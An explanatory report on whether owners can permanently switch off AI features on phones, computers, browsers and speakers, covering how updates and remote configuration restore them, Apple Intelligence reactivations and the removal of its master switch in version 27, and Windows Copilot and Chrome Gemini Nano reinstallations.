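# Can device owners permanently switch off AI features?

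## How AI features reach a device and what "off" can mean

Makers of phones, laptops, televisions and smart speakers keep changing the software on these devices after the sale. The maker signs each update with a cryptographic key, and the device installs only updates that carry that signature. Makers use updates to repair faults and, in recent years, to add AI features to devices people already own, such as assistants that answer questions, tools that rewrite emails and summaries of message threads. Some owners want none of these features and look for a way to refuse them.

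An AI feature is in an off state when it does not run, whatever setting or mechanism keeps it from running. A persistent off state lasts through updates, restarts and changes on the maker's servers until the owner ends it. A reactivation occurs when a feature that the owner had switched off or removed is turned on or installed again without the owner choosing it.

### Four routes onto a device

The most familiar way for AI features to reach a device is an operating system update. Microsoft delivers new Windows 11 features through the same monthly cumulative update that carries security fixes, so an owner who wants the fixes can also receive new features. According to Windows Latest (2026), which draws on Microsoft's support documents, Microsoft first turns a feature on for machines that install an optional preview, then for a wider group once the feature seems stable, and finally ships it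 "enabled-by-default in a subsequent monthly security update". Phone owners face a similar tradeoff. *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026) describes an owner whose iPhone updated overnight and in the morning showed message summaries and suggested replies that she had not asked for. Schulz suggests turning off automatic updates, but warns that this may mean missing security patches.

App updates work the same way on a smaller scale, with each browser or office suite updated by its own maker on its own schedule. The off switch usually arrives in an app update too, and it can come late. Google has offered Gemini Nano, a small AI model that runs inside its Chrome browser, since 2024. In February 2026 it began adding a setting that removes the model, according to the company's statement in Android Authority's *Is Chrome's 4GB 'weights.bin' file spyware?* (2026). Android Authority's *How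 to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that many users still lacked the setting in May.

Gemini Nano arrives by a third route, a background download of model weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), when a web page first calls one of Chrome's built-in AI functions, Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the machine's speed. It then picks a model with about 4 billion parameters, a smaller one with about 2 billion, or a fallback that runs on the ordinary processor. If the hardware is inadequate, it downloads nothing. The download continues if the user closes the tab, and if the user closes the browser, it resumes as long as Chrome is reopened within 30 days. Chrome then checks for a newer model every time it starts, and each update is a complete new download. The file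 takes up 3 to 4 gigabytes, and Android Authority noted that Chrome downloads it without asking or notifying the user. Microsoft's *KB5124880* states that Windows Update also automatically downloads and installs new versions of Phi Silica, Microsoft's local language model.

Finally, the maker can change a feature from its own servers without installing new software, which is called remote configuration. Chrome requests a configuration file from Google at each start and every 30 minutes. According to Google's *Understand Chrome Variations*, this file can turn features on or off, or alter them. Chrome combines the file with a random number stored on the device to decide which group of users the browser belongs to, and the new settings take effect at the next restart. Google uses this to test new features on a fraction of users, and occasionally to shut down a feature that has come under attack.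 The code for an AI feature can therefore be on a laptop before Google turns the feature on.

Smart speakers depend even more on their makers' servers. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that in December 2025 Amazon began moving Prime subscribers' Echo speakers to Alexa+, a generative AI version of its voice assistant, and sent an email saying that the upgrade "won't require any action from you".

### On-device and cloud AI

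An on-device model is stored on the device and runs on its processor. With cloud AI, the device sends a request to a server, which computes the answer and sends it back. Samsung's *How to Tell On-Device and Cloud Galaxy AI Features Apart* lists translation as on-device and image editing and summaries as cloud features. One product often uses both. Apple Intelligence ranks notifications with a model on the phone but sends the owner's description of a picture to Apple's servers, where a larger model draws it. A single feature can also run in either place. According to Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for iOS*, page summaries in Firefox for iPhone may stay on the device where the hardware supports it and otherwise go through servers Mozilla hosts.

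A switch that turns off cloud AI can leave on-device AI running, and vice versa. On Samsung phones, the "Process data only on device" setting cuts Samsung's own AI features off from the cloud. This disables some of them, but the on-device features keep working. Other companies' assistants also keep working, and SlashGear's *Samsung Users* points out that the Gemini and ChatGPT apps still send data to their servers. Chrome's "On-device AI" setting deletes the Gemini Nano file, but a chatbot that runs on a server doesn't need that file. When Microsoft began testing a comparable switch in a preview version of its Edge browser, Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft may finally let you turn off some of Edge’s AI*, observed that it was unclear exactly what the switch turned off.

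On-device and cloud features also leave different traces. An owner who finds a 4-gigabyte model file knows that a model is on the device, and that model will work offline. A cloud feature may leave nothing in storage except a button. It stops working without a connection, but an owner has to watch the device's network traffic to find out whether it is sending data.

### Four levels of "off"

People use the word "off" for at least four conditions:

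- **Hidden from view:** the button or menu entry is gone, but the feature can still run.
- **Disabled:** the feature does not run, though its files may remain.
- **Removed from storage:** the program, the model weights or both are no longer on the device.
- **Prevented from returning:** something stops the feature from being installed or activated again without the owner's choice.

A hypothetical laptop has a writing assistant in its text editor, a stored 4-gigabyte model that the assistant uses, and a chatbot app that sends questions to the maker's servers.

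| Level | Writing assistant | Stored model | Cloud chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | No button in the editor; a keyboard shortcut still starts it | Still there, still updating | No taskbar icon; the app still opens from search |
| Disabled | Does not start, whatever the owner presses | Still fills 4 GB; other apps may still use it | Installed, but sends nothing |
| Removed | Program files gone, if the maker built it as a separate package | File gone, space free | App gone; the service still works in a browser |
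| Prevented from returning | Updates skip it | No feature can download it again | Updates cannot reinstall the app |

Turning off an AI feature at a deeper level does not always turn it off at the shallower ones. If the owner deletes the 4-gigabyte file but leaves the assistant enabled, the system downloads the file again because the assistant needs it. This happened to Chrome users in 2026 when they deleted Gemini Nano by hand and the browser downloaded it again after a restart. Chrome also deletes the model automatically when disk space runs low, and a later call from a web page can bring it back. A missing model file is therefore weak evidence that the feature is off. Disabling the feature without deleting the file wastes storage, but the feature may stay off.

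Makers sometimes use one word for several levels of "off". In Firefox's settings a feature can be "Available", "Enabled" or "Blocked". Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines "Blocked" to mean that the user can't see or use the feature, and that Firefox removes any on-device models it had downloaded. The same page has a master switch, one setting that turns off all of a product's AI features, and Mozilla promises that it will block future features as well. By contrast, Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one* found that an administrator's policy can hide Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, in the Edge browser without removing any code.

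An owner can check the first three levels by looking at the device. The settings page cannot confirm prevention, which depends on how the maker's update system behaves in the future. Notebookcheck ran into this limit with an image generator, the one Windows component that owners can delete. No Microsoft page states whether a later AI update will reinstall it.

### What an off state has to survive

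Each route onto the device is also a route back. An off state that deserves the word "persistent" has to last through all of these events:

- **A security update.** Owners have the strongest reason to accept these, and on Windows they can carry new features that are already on.
- **A feature update.** A new version of the operating system may replace the component that the setting controlled. Staying on the old version works only until its support ends.
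- **An app update.** The new version may rename a setting or discard it. Android Authority warned that a future Chrome update might reset the experimental settings, called flags, that users had changed to keep Gemini Nano away.
- **A remote configuration change.** The maker alters what is active while the installed software stays the same.
- **Account sync.** Signing in can copy settings from another device or from the maker's servers, including an "on" that the owner never chose for this machine.
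- **A factory reset.** The device returns to the maker's software and the maker's defaults, so a choice stored only on the device disappears.
- **The arrival of a feature that did not exist when the owner chose.** Switches for single features cannot cover it. Only a master switch that applies to later features, or a default of off, can.

Account sync can also work in the owner's favour. *Amazon's Forcing Alexa Plus On Prime Members*, from Make Tech Easier, describes how one spoken request to disable Alexa+ returns every device on the account to the old assistant. The choice evidently applies to the account rather than the speaker, so a replacement speaker would probably inherit it. By contrast, *How to remove AI from your life*, Morgan's guide for the British consumer group Which?, explains that owners must untick Copilot separately in the desktop versions of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and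 that the setting applies only to the device in use.

### Defaults, and who can change them

Some AI features stay off until the owner turns them on, while others run until the owner finds the setting to turn them off. Recall, a Windows function that saves snapshots of the screen for the owner to search later, is off by default, although Morgan adds that people can easily agree to it during setup without realising what it does. Copilot in Word is on by default.

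The maker can also move a feature from one group to the other. Alexa+ began as an upgrade that Echo owners could request, and later became one they had to reverse if they didn't want it. If the software stores only "on" or "off", it cannot distinguish an owner who refused a feature from one who never opened the settings page, so a new default may turn the feature on for both. A third value, "never set", lets it distinguish the two. Google's policy for Chrome's remote configuration has this third value. An organisation that leaves the policy unset gets the default, which is on, while one that has chosen "disable" keeps its choice. If a feature is off only by default, the maker can still turn it on by changing the default.

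On a managed device, an organisation's administrator controls these settings through policies, often with stronger tools than a private owner has. Google's *Manage the Chrome variations framework* lets administrators accept all remote changes, only critical fixes, or none. Google advises against accepting none because it can delay urgent security repairs. Accepting only critical fixes separates repairs from new features, which a private owner of a Windows laptop cannot do with a monthly update. Microsoft also keeps some new Windows features temporarily off for organisations, to give them time to prepare. Notebookcheck found that Windows Home, the edition on many private laptops, is missing from Microsoft's list of AI policies. Employees using managed laptops may have the least control of all. Morgan notes that people signed in with a work or school account might not see the Copilot option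 at all.

### What counts as an AI feature

Switching off "all AI" is hard to define because ordinary software has long used machine learning. The European Union's AI Act covers any machine-based system that, among other conditions, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, give an email spam filter as an example. Face unlock would surely qualify as well, because Apple matches faces with neural networks that it developed using over a billion images. An owner who switched off everything within the legal definition would lose the spam filter and have to unlock the device with a passcode.

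Mozilla's controls are narrower, covering generative AI, which produces text, images or summaries, but not autocorrect, autocomplete or older machine learning that classifies, ranks or personalises. This is closer to what annoyed owners mean by AI, but the boundary is unclear. Apple labels its notification ranking as Apple Intelligence, for example, while Mozilla counts ranking as traditional. A system's age is also a poor guide. The Commission's guidelines suggest that long use can mark a system as basic data processing, outside the definition of an AI system, but *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, objects that length of use should be irrelevant.

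Product names can also mislead owners. Android phones contain a component called Android System Intelligence, and its settings page may offer a "Disable" button. According to Engadget's *What is Android System Intelligence*, this component runs live captions, song recognition and app predictions, while the Gemini Nano models run in a separate system service, AICore. An owner who presses the button to get rid of generative AI would therefore lose features such as live captions without removing the Gemini Nano models.

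The complaints that reach Which? and Schulz are about assistants, chatbots and automatic summaries. The useful definition of "AI feature" here is therefore a function that runs on a generative model, or any assistant built around one. This excludes spam filters, face unlock and ordinary autocorrect, so an off switch for AI features doesn't need to disable them.

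## Apple devices: AI features that came back after updates

Apple Intelligence is the set of generative AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers, such as writing help, message summaries and image generation. It had a master switch, but in February and March 2025 some owners who had turned the switch off found the features on again after installing an update. Apple removed the switch in September 2026, with version 27 of its operating systems.

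### From opt-in to on by default

At first, owners had to turn Apple Intelligence on themselves. macOS 15.3, released on January 27, 2025, was the first version to turn it on by default, according to Penn ISC, the University of Pennsylvania's computing department. iOS 18.3 and iPadOS 18.3 made the same change on phones and tablets. The change applied to every device able to run the features, such as the iPhone 15 Pro and any Mac with Apple's own processors. Apple wrote in its developer notes, quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Intelligence to Be Enabled on All Compatible Devices* (2025), that "Apple Intelligence will be enabled automatically during Mac onboarding". Owners who did not want it had to find the setting to turn it off afterwards.

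Setup Assistant is the program that runs onboarding, the series of screens an owner clicks through on a new Mac and sometimes after an update. Four days before the release, AJPinto (2025), in *MacOS 15.3RC Apple Intellegence behavior*, warned fellow Mac administrators that Apple had removed the Apple Intelligence screen's option to set up the features later, so a user could only enable them or go back a step.

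According to heise online's *iOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1*, Apple Intelligence apparently stayed off after the updates to iOS 18.3 and macOS 15.3 if the owner had already turned it off.

### The updates of February and March 2025

On February 10, 2025, Apple released iOS 18.3.1, iPadOS 18.3.1 and macOS 15.3.1, with security fixes that it recommended for all users. Complaints that the updates had turned Apple Intelligence back on began almost at once. MacRumors staff turned the features off on four devices and then installed the updates, according to the site's *Apple's Latest Updates Re-Enable Apple Intelligence on Some Devices*. The features stayed off on an iPhone 16 Pro, an iPhone 15 Pro and an iPad Pro, but the update re-enabled them on a Mac mini.

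Jeff Johnson, a software developer who gathered early complaints, got the opposite result with his own Mac mini. Tsai (2025), in *Archive for February 11, 2025*, quotes Johnson as saying that when he updated two Macs, Apple Intelligence came back on a MacBook Pro but stayed off on the Mac mini. The model of computer therefore does not explain the difference.

A welcome screen might explain why Apple Intelligence turned on after updates on some devices but not others. MacRumors saw a screen announcing Apple Intelligence on the Mac mini but not on the other three devices. Johnson saw Setup Assistant after the update only on the MacBook Pro. The screen presented the features and had only a "Continue" button, without the usual "Set Up Later". The features also turned on for some of heise online's own devices, and it likewise reported that users could not reject or skip the screen and that clicking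 "Continue" apparently activated the features. The device then downloaded the language models, which took up about 6 gigabytes at the time.

9to5Mac's *Bug in macOS and iOS updates re-enables Apple Intelligence* adds a comparison by the security researcher Will Dormann, who updated two iPhones. Both showed a general welcome screen in several languages, but only the newer phone went on to the Apple Intelligence screen, which turned the features on. This fits Johnson's explanation but does not isolate the cause, because the older phone could not run Apple Intelligence.

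The evidence for this explanation is that the Setup Assistant screen and the change appeared together. Nobody triggered the screen deliberately to test its effect. But the explanation also fits Apple's notes for macOS 15.3, according to which onboarding turns the features on. If the 15.3.1 update took some owners through onboarding again, their Macs would have applied the new default and overridden their earlier choice to keep the features off. None of these accounts explains why Setup Assistant appeared on one Mac and not on another with the same update.

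This counts as a reactivation even though these owners pressed "Continue", because the screen offered no way to decline and they had to press the button to use the computer.

Reports like these establish that reactivation happened and with which updates, but not how often. Johnson, Dormann and MacRumors together describe seven devices able to run Apple Intelligence, and it switched on in three of them. Tsai's page also has a first-person report of a Mac on which the features switched on after its owner had turned them off. That makes four out of eight, but people are far more likely to write about a device that changed than one that did not. TechYes' *Apple intelligence ios 18 3 1 macos 15 3 1 update* reports that the features did not switch on in any of the devices TechYes updated. Measuring the rate would require a sample of owners who had turned the features off, chosen without regard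 to what the update then did.

The same thing happened in March with the next update, iOS 18.3.2. MacRumors' *PSA* described the same screen with "Continue" as the only option, and advised owners to check the setting on each device after updating. heise online's *Apple Intelligence* confirmed the reports but added that the change did not affect all users. AppleInsider's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence*, from that spring, told readers that Apple turned the features back on with every update. That overstates the evidence, since three of MacRumors' four devices had kept their setting in February.

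### Bug or decision

In February, 9to5Mac called the reactivation "clearly a bug" and expected Apple to fix it in the next updates. Heise online left open whether it was a bug. In March, MacRumors called it a decision, noting that Apple had changed nothing despite the complaints about 18.3.1. None of the three outlets quotes an explanation from Apple, though TechYes says it asked the company for comment.

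The uneven results suggest a bug, since a company that wanted to override every refusal could have done so on every device, and the January updates had apparently respected the setting. Apple had also had a similar fault before. In February 2022 Tsai published a post titled *Bug Opted Users Back In to Sharing Siri Recordings*, about a setting that governs whether Apple receives recordings of what people say to Siri, its voice assistant. That bug did not turn any AI feature back on, but it also reversed the choice of users who had opted out.

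The strongest evidence that Apple turned AI features back on deliberately is that they came back on again with iOS 18.3.2, a month after the press had described the problem and its likely cause. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a month is a short time to diagnose an intermittent fault and ship a fix.

Apple deliberately removed the "set up later" option from the screen. Administrators saw the change in the test version, and Apple's notes describe automatic activation as the intended behaviour. But showing that screen to people who had already refused may have been an accident. A "No" button would have made such an accident harmless, because those owners could have refused again.

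### Version 27 without a master switch

Apple released iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, with Siri AI, a conversational version of its assistant. Manual do Usuário's *Apple Intelligence may become mandatory in iOS and macOS 27* had already compared the settings screens in June, when the first test version came out, and found that the option to turn off Apple Intelligence was gone. Fleishman (2026), in *Siri Classic brings old things back to life*, confirmed that the finished versions for iPhone, iPad and Mac also omitted it.

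Owners who had turned Apple's AI features off with the old switch found them on again after upgrading. *I Said No and Apple Said Yes* (Tsai, 2026) quotes David Bushell, who had turned off "Apple Intelligence & Siri" on a Mac and found the features on after installing macOS 27. *Deleting Apple Intelligence on iOS27* describes the same problem on an iPhone. Its author, Svetlin, had kept Apple Intelligence off since iOS 18. After the upgrade to a test version of iOS 27, the phone had downloaded 9 gigabytes of model files without asking, and writing tools that Svetlin did not want were available.

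A commenter on the forum Hacker News pointed out a mistake in Bushell's account. Bushell thought that a setting with the options "Off", "15 minutes" and "7 days" was a schedule for sending personal data to Apple, but it controls a report that shows the owner what the Mac has already sent. Tsai accepted the correction but stood by the main complaint, that Bushell had turned a feature off and Apple had turned it on with no way to turn it off again. Bushell also found several Siri processes still running after turning Siri off. This is weak evidence of an active AI feature, since a background process can run without doing anything the owner would notice.

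Tsai added that an owner cannot stop the features from sending data to Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle requests too demanding for the device. In *Apple Intelligence Management*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple product manager confirmed that organisations also cannot limit Apple Intelligence to its on-device features, although they can turn off individual features.

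According to *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* (Miller, 2026), Apple will use an owner's data to improve its models only if the owner opts in. However, Apple no longer asks before it puts the models on the owner's phone.

### The settings that remain

Without a master switch, an owner has to turn the features off one at a time, in several places. Some of the controls are in Screen Time, the settings parents use to limit what children can do on a device. On an iPhone, according to Fleishman, they are under Settings > Screen Time > Content & Privacy Restrictions > Siri. The restrictions are off by default, so the owner must first turn them on. They can then block writing assistance, image creation and the extension that passes requests to ChatGPT. The same menu offers Siri Classic, which Fleishman found almost identical to the assistant in the previous version.

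An older Apple guide already describes how to use Screen Time to block Writing Tools, image creation and ChatGPT on an iPhone, so Apple did not build these blocks to replace the master switch. In the versions that guide covers, owners also had the master switch, which they no longer have.

Other features have their own settings. An owner who wants no summaries has to turn them off separately in Messages, in Mail and for notifications. Suggested replies and voicemail suggestions also have to be turned off separately. Apple's guide for macOS 27 also lists settings for the information cards that appear during phone calls and the writing prompts in the Journal app.

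| Setting in version 27 | What it turns off | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Siri off | The assistant | Writing tools and model files, on Svetlin's iPhone |
| Siri Classic | Siri AI | Summaries, image features and writing tools |
| Screen Time restrictions | Writing help, image creation and ChatGPT, each separately | Summaries in Mail, Messages and notifications |
| Settings for each app | That app's summaries or suggestions | The AI features of every other app |
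| Siri language that Apple Intelligence does not support | Apple Intelligence, as long as the language stays unsupported | An assistant in a language the owner may not want |

The language setting in the last row is a workaround that users discovered. Apple's page about version 27 lists a requirement that the device and Siri use the same supported language. Apple warns that Apple Intelligence might become unavailable after a change of Siri language, until the new language has downloaded and matches the device. An owner can use this to make Apple Intelligence unavailable by choosing a language that isn't among the 16 supported, which include English, Turkish and Vietnamese. Fleishman notes that this can cause inconveniences. The obvious one is that anyone who still uses Siri must speak to it in the chosen language.

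Choosing an unsupported language is an unreliable way to keep Apple's AI features off, because it depends on a technical requirement that Apple introduced for its own reasons and can drop. Apple also keeps adding languages. iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) reported that Siri AI would start in English, with more languages to follow. This method would stop working once Apple supported the owner's chosen language.

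Apple's support pages do not indicate that a master switch still exists elsewhere. On the page about version 27, Apple tells owners that Apple Intelligence is "automatically available" when they update, and gives no instructions for declining it. The Mac guide has a page titled *Turn off and restrict access to Apple Intelligence features*, but its entries all cover particular features. *Change Intelligence & Siri settings in Screen Time on Mac* lists an option named "Apple Intelligence", which looks like the old switch. Apple describes it as covering image creation, Writing Tools and extensions, so it blocks more than one feature, but the description does not mention summaries in Mail or Messages.

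Fleishman still described the switch as missing in his November 2 column, seven weeks after the release. Later releases in the 27 series may differ, and owners can check by looking for an Apple Intelligence setting under Siri.

### The comparison with Spotlight

The removal of the switch is unlikely to have been a bug. Users noticed its absence in June, and three months later Apple shipped the finished version without it, along with a guide organised around individual settings. The remaining dispute is whether the decision was reasonable.

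John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, thought the demand for a switch was misplaced. In a post quoted in *Mandatory Apple Intelligence* (Tsai, 2026), he compared it to asking for a switch to turn off Spotlight, Apple's built-in search. The comparison implies that Apple Intelligence is now part of the operating system. On that view, an owner can reasonably ask to turn off summaries or an image generator, but "Apple Intelligence" as a whole is no longer one thing that a switch could control.

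Tsai replied that owners can turn Spotlight off. They can disable both the search window and the file index behind it, except on certain backup disks, and Tsai thinks this is good. Spotlight is therefore a bad example, but this doesn't refute the general argument, since some parts of an operating system have no off switch and nobody expects one.

The history of Apple Intelligence is a better reply to Gruber. Through version 26, one master switch controlled it even though it already worked in Mail, Messages, Photos and Notes. Version 27 ties the features more tightly to the rest of the system. Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, whom Tsai also quotes, found that in the test version a Spotlight query led to Siri by default, and that reaching an ordinary web search took several taps. A master switch would now also have to restore the older search, which is more work for Apple. People who never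 open an AI app also now run into the assistant whenever they search in Spotlight.

Fleishman understood why Apple would not want a simple off switch just when Siri had begun to do most of what the company had promised. But Fleishman considered the return to Siri Classic a half measure for people who do not want to use large language models in any substantive form.

By October, however, Gruber had pointed to a problem for organisations whose rules forbid using or installing AI, according to Ben (2026) in *macOS 27*, an article for the German site ifun. These organisations could not adopt macOS 27 as long as Apple Intelligence remained a fixed part of it. They can keep their Macs on older versions for now, but Ben expects that option to disappear as Apple sells new Macs that run only the newer systems.

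### Whether turning the features off frees storage

The model files take up more space with each generation. In early 2025 the usual figure was up to 7 gigabytes per device, though AppleInsider measured 6.22 gigabytes on an iPhone and 10.73 on a MacBook Pro. For version 27, Apple says the files need up to 14 gigabytes on its more powerful recent devices, including the iPhone 17 Pro and Macs with an M3 chip or later and at least 12 gigabytes of memory. Most other devices need up to 8 gigabytes, and an Apple Watch needs up to 1.5. A screenshot in Ben's article shows 14.29 gigabytes on a Mac running version 27.0.1. Apple says usage can temporarily exceed the stated limits after an update because new models arrive before the old ones are removed. On a computer with 256 gigabytes of storage, 14 gigabytes is more than 5 percent of the disk.

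For versions before 27, published advice conflicts on whether the master switch deleted these files:

- Popular Science's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence on all your Apple devices* told readers that turning the switch off hid the features and removed the models.
- MacRumors' *Save 7GB of iPhone Storage Just by Toggling This Switch* made the saving its headline.
- UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026), which the university last checked on August 28, 2026, gives the same account of automatic removal.
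- Under AppleInsider's article, a reader with an iPad and a MacBook Air complained of finding no good way to delete the data. Another commenter, Mike Wuerthele, replied that it deletes itself when the feature is off.

BusinessGhana's *Take Back Your iPhone Storage* describes a test that may explain the disagreement. After the tester turned Apple Intelligence off, the iPhone's storage list still showed its files. The tester then filled the phone with other data, and the listed amount fell from 5.89 to 2.87 gigabytes. This suggests that once the feature was off, iOS deleted its files only when it needed the space. Owners could therefore see different results depending on whether their phones had run short of space since they turned the feature off. However, the test covered only one phone, and nearly half of the data was still there at the end.

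Version 27 has no master switch that owners can use to trigger the deletion. Ben reports that turning off individual features leaves the models on the Mac, and that Apple provides no way to delete them. Apple's guide to turning the features off on a Mac does not mention the model files. The free tool RemoveMacAI deletes them and blocks the download that would bring them back, so macOS 27 can evidently run without the models.

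An owner can therefore disable many of the features by going through every setting in the table, but the model files stay, and Apple can replace them with newer models in any later update. Before version 27, the master switch turned the features off together and, at least sometimes, caused the files to be removed.

### In the European Union and China

The February 2025 reactivations probably did not affect most iPhone and iPad owners in the European Union. At the time, according to heise online, Apple offered Apple Intelligence in the EU only in English and only on Macs. iPhone and iPad owners there could get it only through a workaround with a non-EU account. Heise online expected Apple to launch the features across the EU that April, also turned on by default.

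In version 27 the difference is narrower. Apple's page lists the new photo editing, image generation and browsing features as available to EU residents on iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Vision Pro. Siri AI is the exception, as it "will not initially be available in the EU on iOS", according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. iPhone in Canada reported that EU residents can still use it on a Mac, an Apple Watch or a Vision Pro.

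European owners have no master switch for AI features either. Ben's article describes macOS 27 as German users have it and reports no central off switch. Apple chose to leave Siri AI off European iPhones, and the word "initially" suggests that the company plans to add it later.

Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China. Apple says that once it becomes available there, people will be able to activate it on devices they have already bought and use a core set of features.

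## Windows, Chrome, Android and televisions: AI software that returned or could not be removed

Apple's updates switched AI features back on, apparently through a welcome screen. Other companies' AI software has come back, or stayed against the owner's wishes, in different ways. Windows updates installed an assistant that users had not asked for. Chrome downloaded a model file again after users deleted it. Google let its Gemini assistant do more on Android phones than a setting had previously allowed. LG gave its televisions a Copilot tile that owners could hide but not delete.

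### Reinstallation: the two Copilot apps on Windows

Until September 2026 Microsoft had two Windows apps with nearly the same name. Microsoft Copilot (package name Microsoft.Copilot) was a chatbot for personal accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot was for work and school accounts, and gave access to the AI functions of Word, Excel and the other Office programs. According to Devicie's *How to deploy Microsoft 365 Copilot on Windows devices*, Microsoft built it on an older app, "Microsoft 365 (Office)", and kept that app's package name, Microsoft.MicrosoftOfficeHub. Removing one package leaves the other in place, so a complaint that "Copilot came back" can refer to either app.

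Three events are behind most of the reports:

| | Late 2024 | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| App | Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| What installed it | Monthly Windows updates | Microsoft's repair, after a bug had deleted the app | The updater of the Office desktop programs |
| Computers | Windows 11 (22H2 to 24H2) and Windows 10 (22H2) | Some Windows 11 PCs | Windows PCs with business versions of the Office programs |
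| Microsoft's explanation | Intentional | Repair of a bug | Simpler access to Copilot |
| Did people who had removed the app get it back? | Microsoft did not address this | Microsoft did not address this | No, according to Microsoft |

The 2024 installations surprised administrators. In *Changes coming to the Copilot experience for Windows* (2024), Microsoft had told them that employees would reach Copilot through the Microsoft 365 app, and had promised to respect the preferences of organisations that had not enabled an earlier preview. It did not mention that an update would install the separate Microsoft Copilot app. In late November administrators reported that the app had appeared in the Start menu of work computers after monthly updates. Microsoft responded in a notice whose successive versions are kept by BugZero (2024). On November 26 it acknowledged the reports and wrote that it was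 investigating. On December 10 it described the installation as "intentional as previously announced", dated it to updates released since late September, and promised to revise its documentation "to reduce any confusion".

Microsoft's advice in that notice was also confusing. Microsoft told administrators that the app would not install on computers where they had already enabled a policy called TurnOffWindowsCopilot, but not to use that policy to block the app because it would soon be retired. Instead, they were to set up AppLocker, a Windows tool that controls which programs may run, before installing the update. An AppLocker rule against Copilot prevents the app from being installed, or from starting if it is already installed.

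The notice also explains how to uninstall the app, but in it Microsoft does not promise that the app will stay uninstalled. It lists removal and prevention as separate steps, which suggests that removing the app does not prevent its return. In *Microsoft fixes a Windows 11 bug that removed Copilot*, Endicott mentions seeing many users complain that Copilot reappeared after a Windows update. The complaints are consistent with the notice, but Endicott gives no Windows versions or dates and did no testing. They are weaker evidence than the reports about Apple, in which named people compared particular devices before and after an update.

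Endicott's article describes the opposite fault, a March 2025 Windows 11 update that uninstalled the Microsoft Copilot app from some PCs and unpinned it from the taskbar. Microsoft called this unintentional, fixed it, and announced that "the affected devices are being returned to their original state". For owners who had already removed Copilot, that state was a PC without it. But unless Windows records who removed the app, their PCs look the same as those affected by the bug, and Microsoft did not explain how its repair distinguished between them. The repair may have reinstalled Copilot for people who had removed it, but neither Microsoft's statement nor Endicott's article shows that it did.

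The Microsoft 365 Copilot app arrived through the Office programs rather than through Windows updates. Microsoft (2025) first told administrators of the plan to install it automatically in September 2025. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot will be automatically installed on 365 Clients in October* (2025) gave the original start date as October, which Microsoft later moved to December. On March 16, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had paused the installations, citing a technical issue on its support pages. Neowin's *Microsoft resumes forced Copilot app installation on some Windows PCs* (2026) reported that the company restarted them in June and planned to finish by mid-July. Microsoft said this would let employees "easily discover" the AI tools.

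Microsoft limited the June installation to computers with commercial versions of the Office programs, which excluded household subscriptions. The programs also had to be version 2511 or later and on one of Microsoft's two faster update schedules. The app can take up to seven days to arrive after the update, and it installs in the background without a prompt. An administrator can block the installation beforehand by clearing a check box in the Microsoft 365 Apps admin center. Otherwise, an employee can only uninstall the app afterwards.

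Microsoft exempted customers in the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It gives no reason in its notice, though TechRadar linked the exemption to recent EU rulings. The exemption depends on where the organisation is registered with Microsoft, not where the computer is. Going by the examples in Microsoft's deployment FAQ, an American company's laptop in France still gets the app.

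The FAQ says the automatic installation "happens only once" and that a user who then uninstalls the app has to take action to get it back. The 2024 notice made no such promise. But someone who installed the app by hand and removed it before the automatic installation reached the computer could still receive it once. The automatic installation also covers the whole computer, so everyone who uses it gets the app, including people who never had it. The FAQ dates from the pause, and Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew the promise in its June notice. If the promise still holds, a person who had received the app over the winter and uninstalled it should not have got it again in June.

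### Renewed download: the model file in Chrome

Windows installed whole programs, but the software that kept returning in Chrome is a single file of about 4 gigabytes, weights.bin, which contains the Gemini Nano model. Chrome uses the model to detect scam pages and help write text, and lets websites use it through built-in functions.

Alexander Hanff's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, published by That Privacy Guy, has the most detailed record of how the file arrives. On April 23, 2026, Hanff created a fresh Chrome profile on a Mac for one of his automated privacy checks of websites. A program then used the profile to load pages without any keyboard or mouse input. A few days later the profile contained the model. To find out when it had arrived, Hanff read macOS's log of every file change, which Chrome cannot edit. Chrome had created the model's folder on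 the afternoon of April 24 and moved the finished file into place 14 minutes and 28 seconds later. It had also unpacked a security update in the same few minutes.

This shows that the file can arrive without a person doing anything in the browser, but not that Chrome downloads the model regardless of what happens there. A web page can trigger the download by calling one of the AI functions. According to Google's developer documentation, a page in a fresh profile can sometimes trigger it just by checking whether the model is available, if AI scam detection is active. Hanff's program was visiting websites in a new profile, so one of those pages may have triggered the download. Hanff attributes it to a flag, switched on in that profile, for downloading the model in the background. Under either explanation, the download began without anyone asking the owner.

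Deleting the file does not work for long because the AI features that depend on it stay on, and Chrome keeps a separate record of whether the computer qualifies for the model. Chrome downloads the file again when one of those features needs the model or when the browser next determines that the profile is eligible. Hanff cites several independent reports from Windows users who went through this cycle more than once.

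Chrome deletes the model when disk space runs low or when the computer has not met the requirements for 30 days, which can include using the AI functions. Kerns (2026), in *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*, reported that Chrome needs about 20 gigabytes of free space and an unmetered connection before it first downloads the model. A laptop with a nearly full disk may therefore not receive the model until its owner deletes some old photographs.

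Google replied to the complaints in May 2026. In Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), a spokesperson defended the model as a way to provide scam detection and other functions without sending the user's data to the cloud. The spokesperson also promised that the model would "no longer download or update" once an owner turned it off with the new setting. Android Authority's reporter could not find the setting in Chrome on a Mac.

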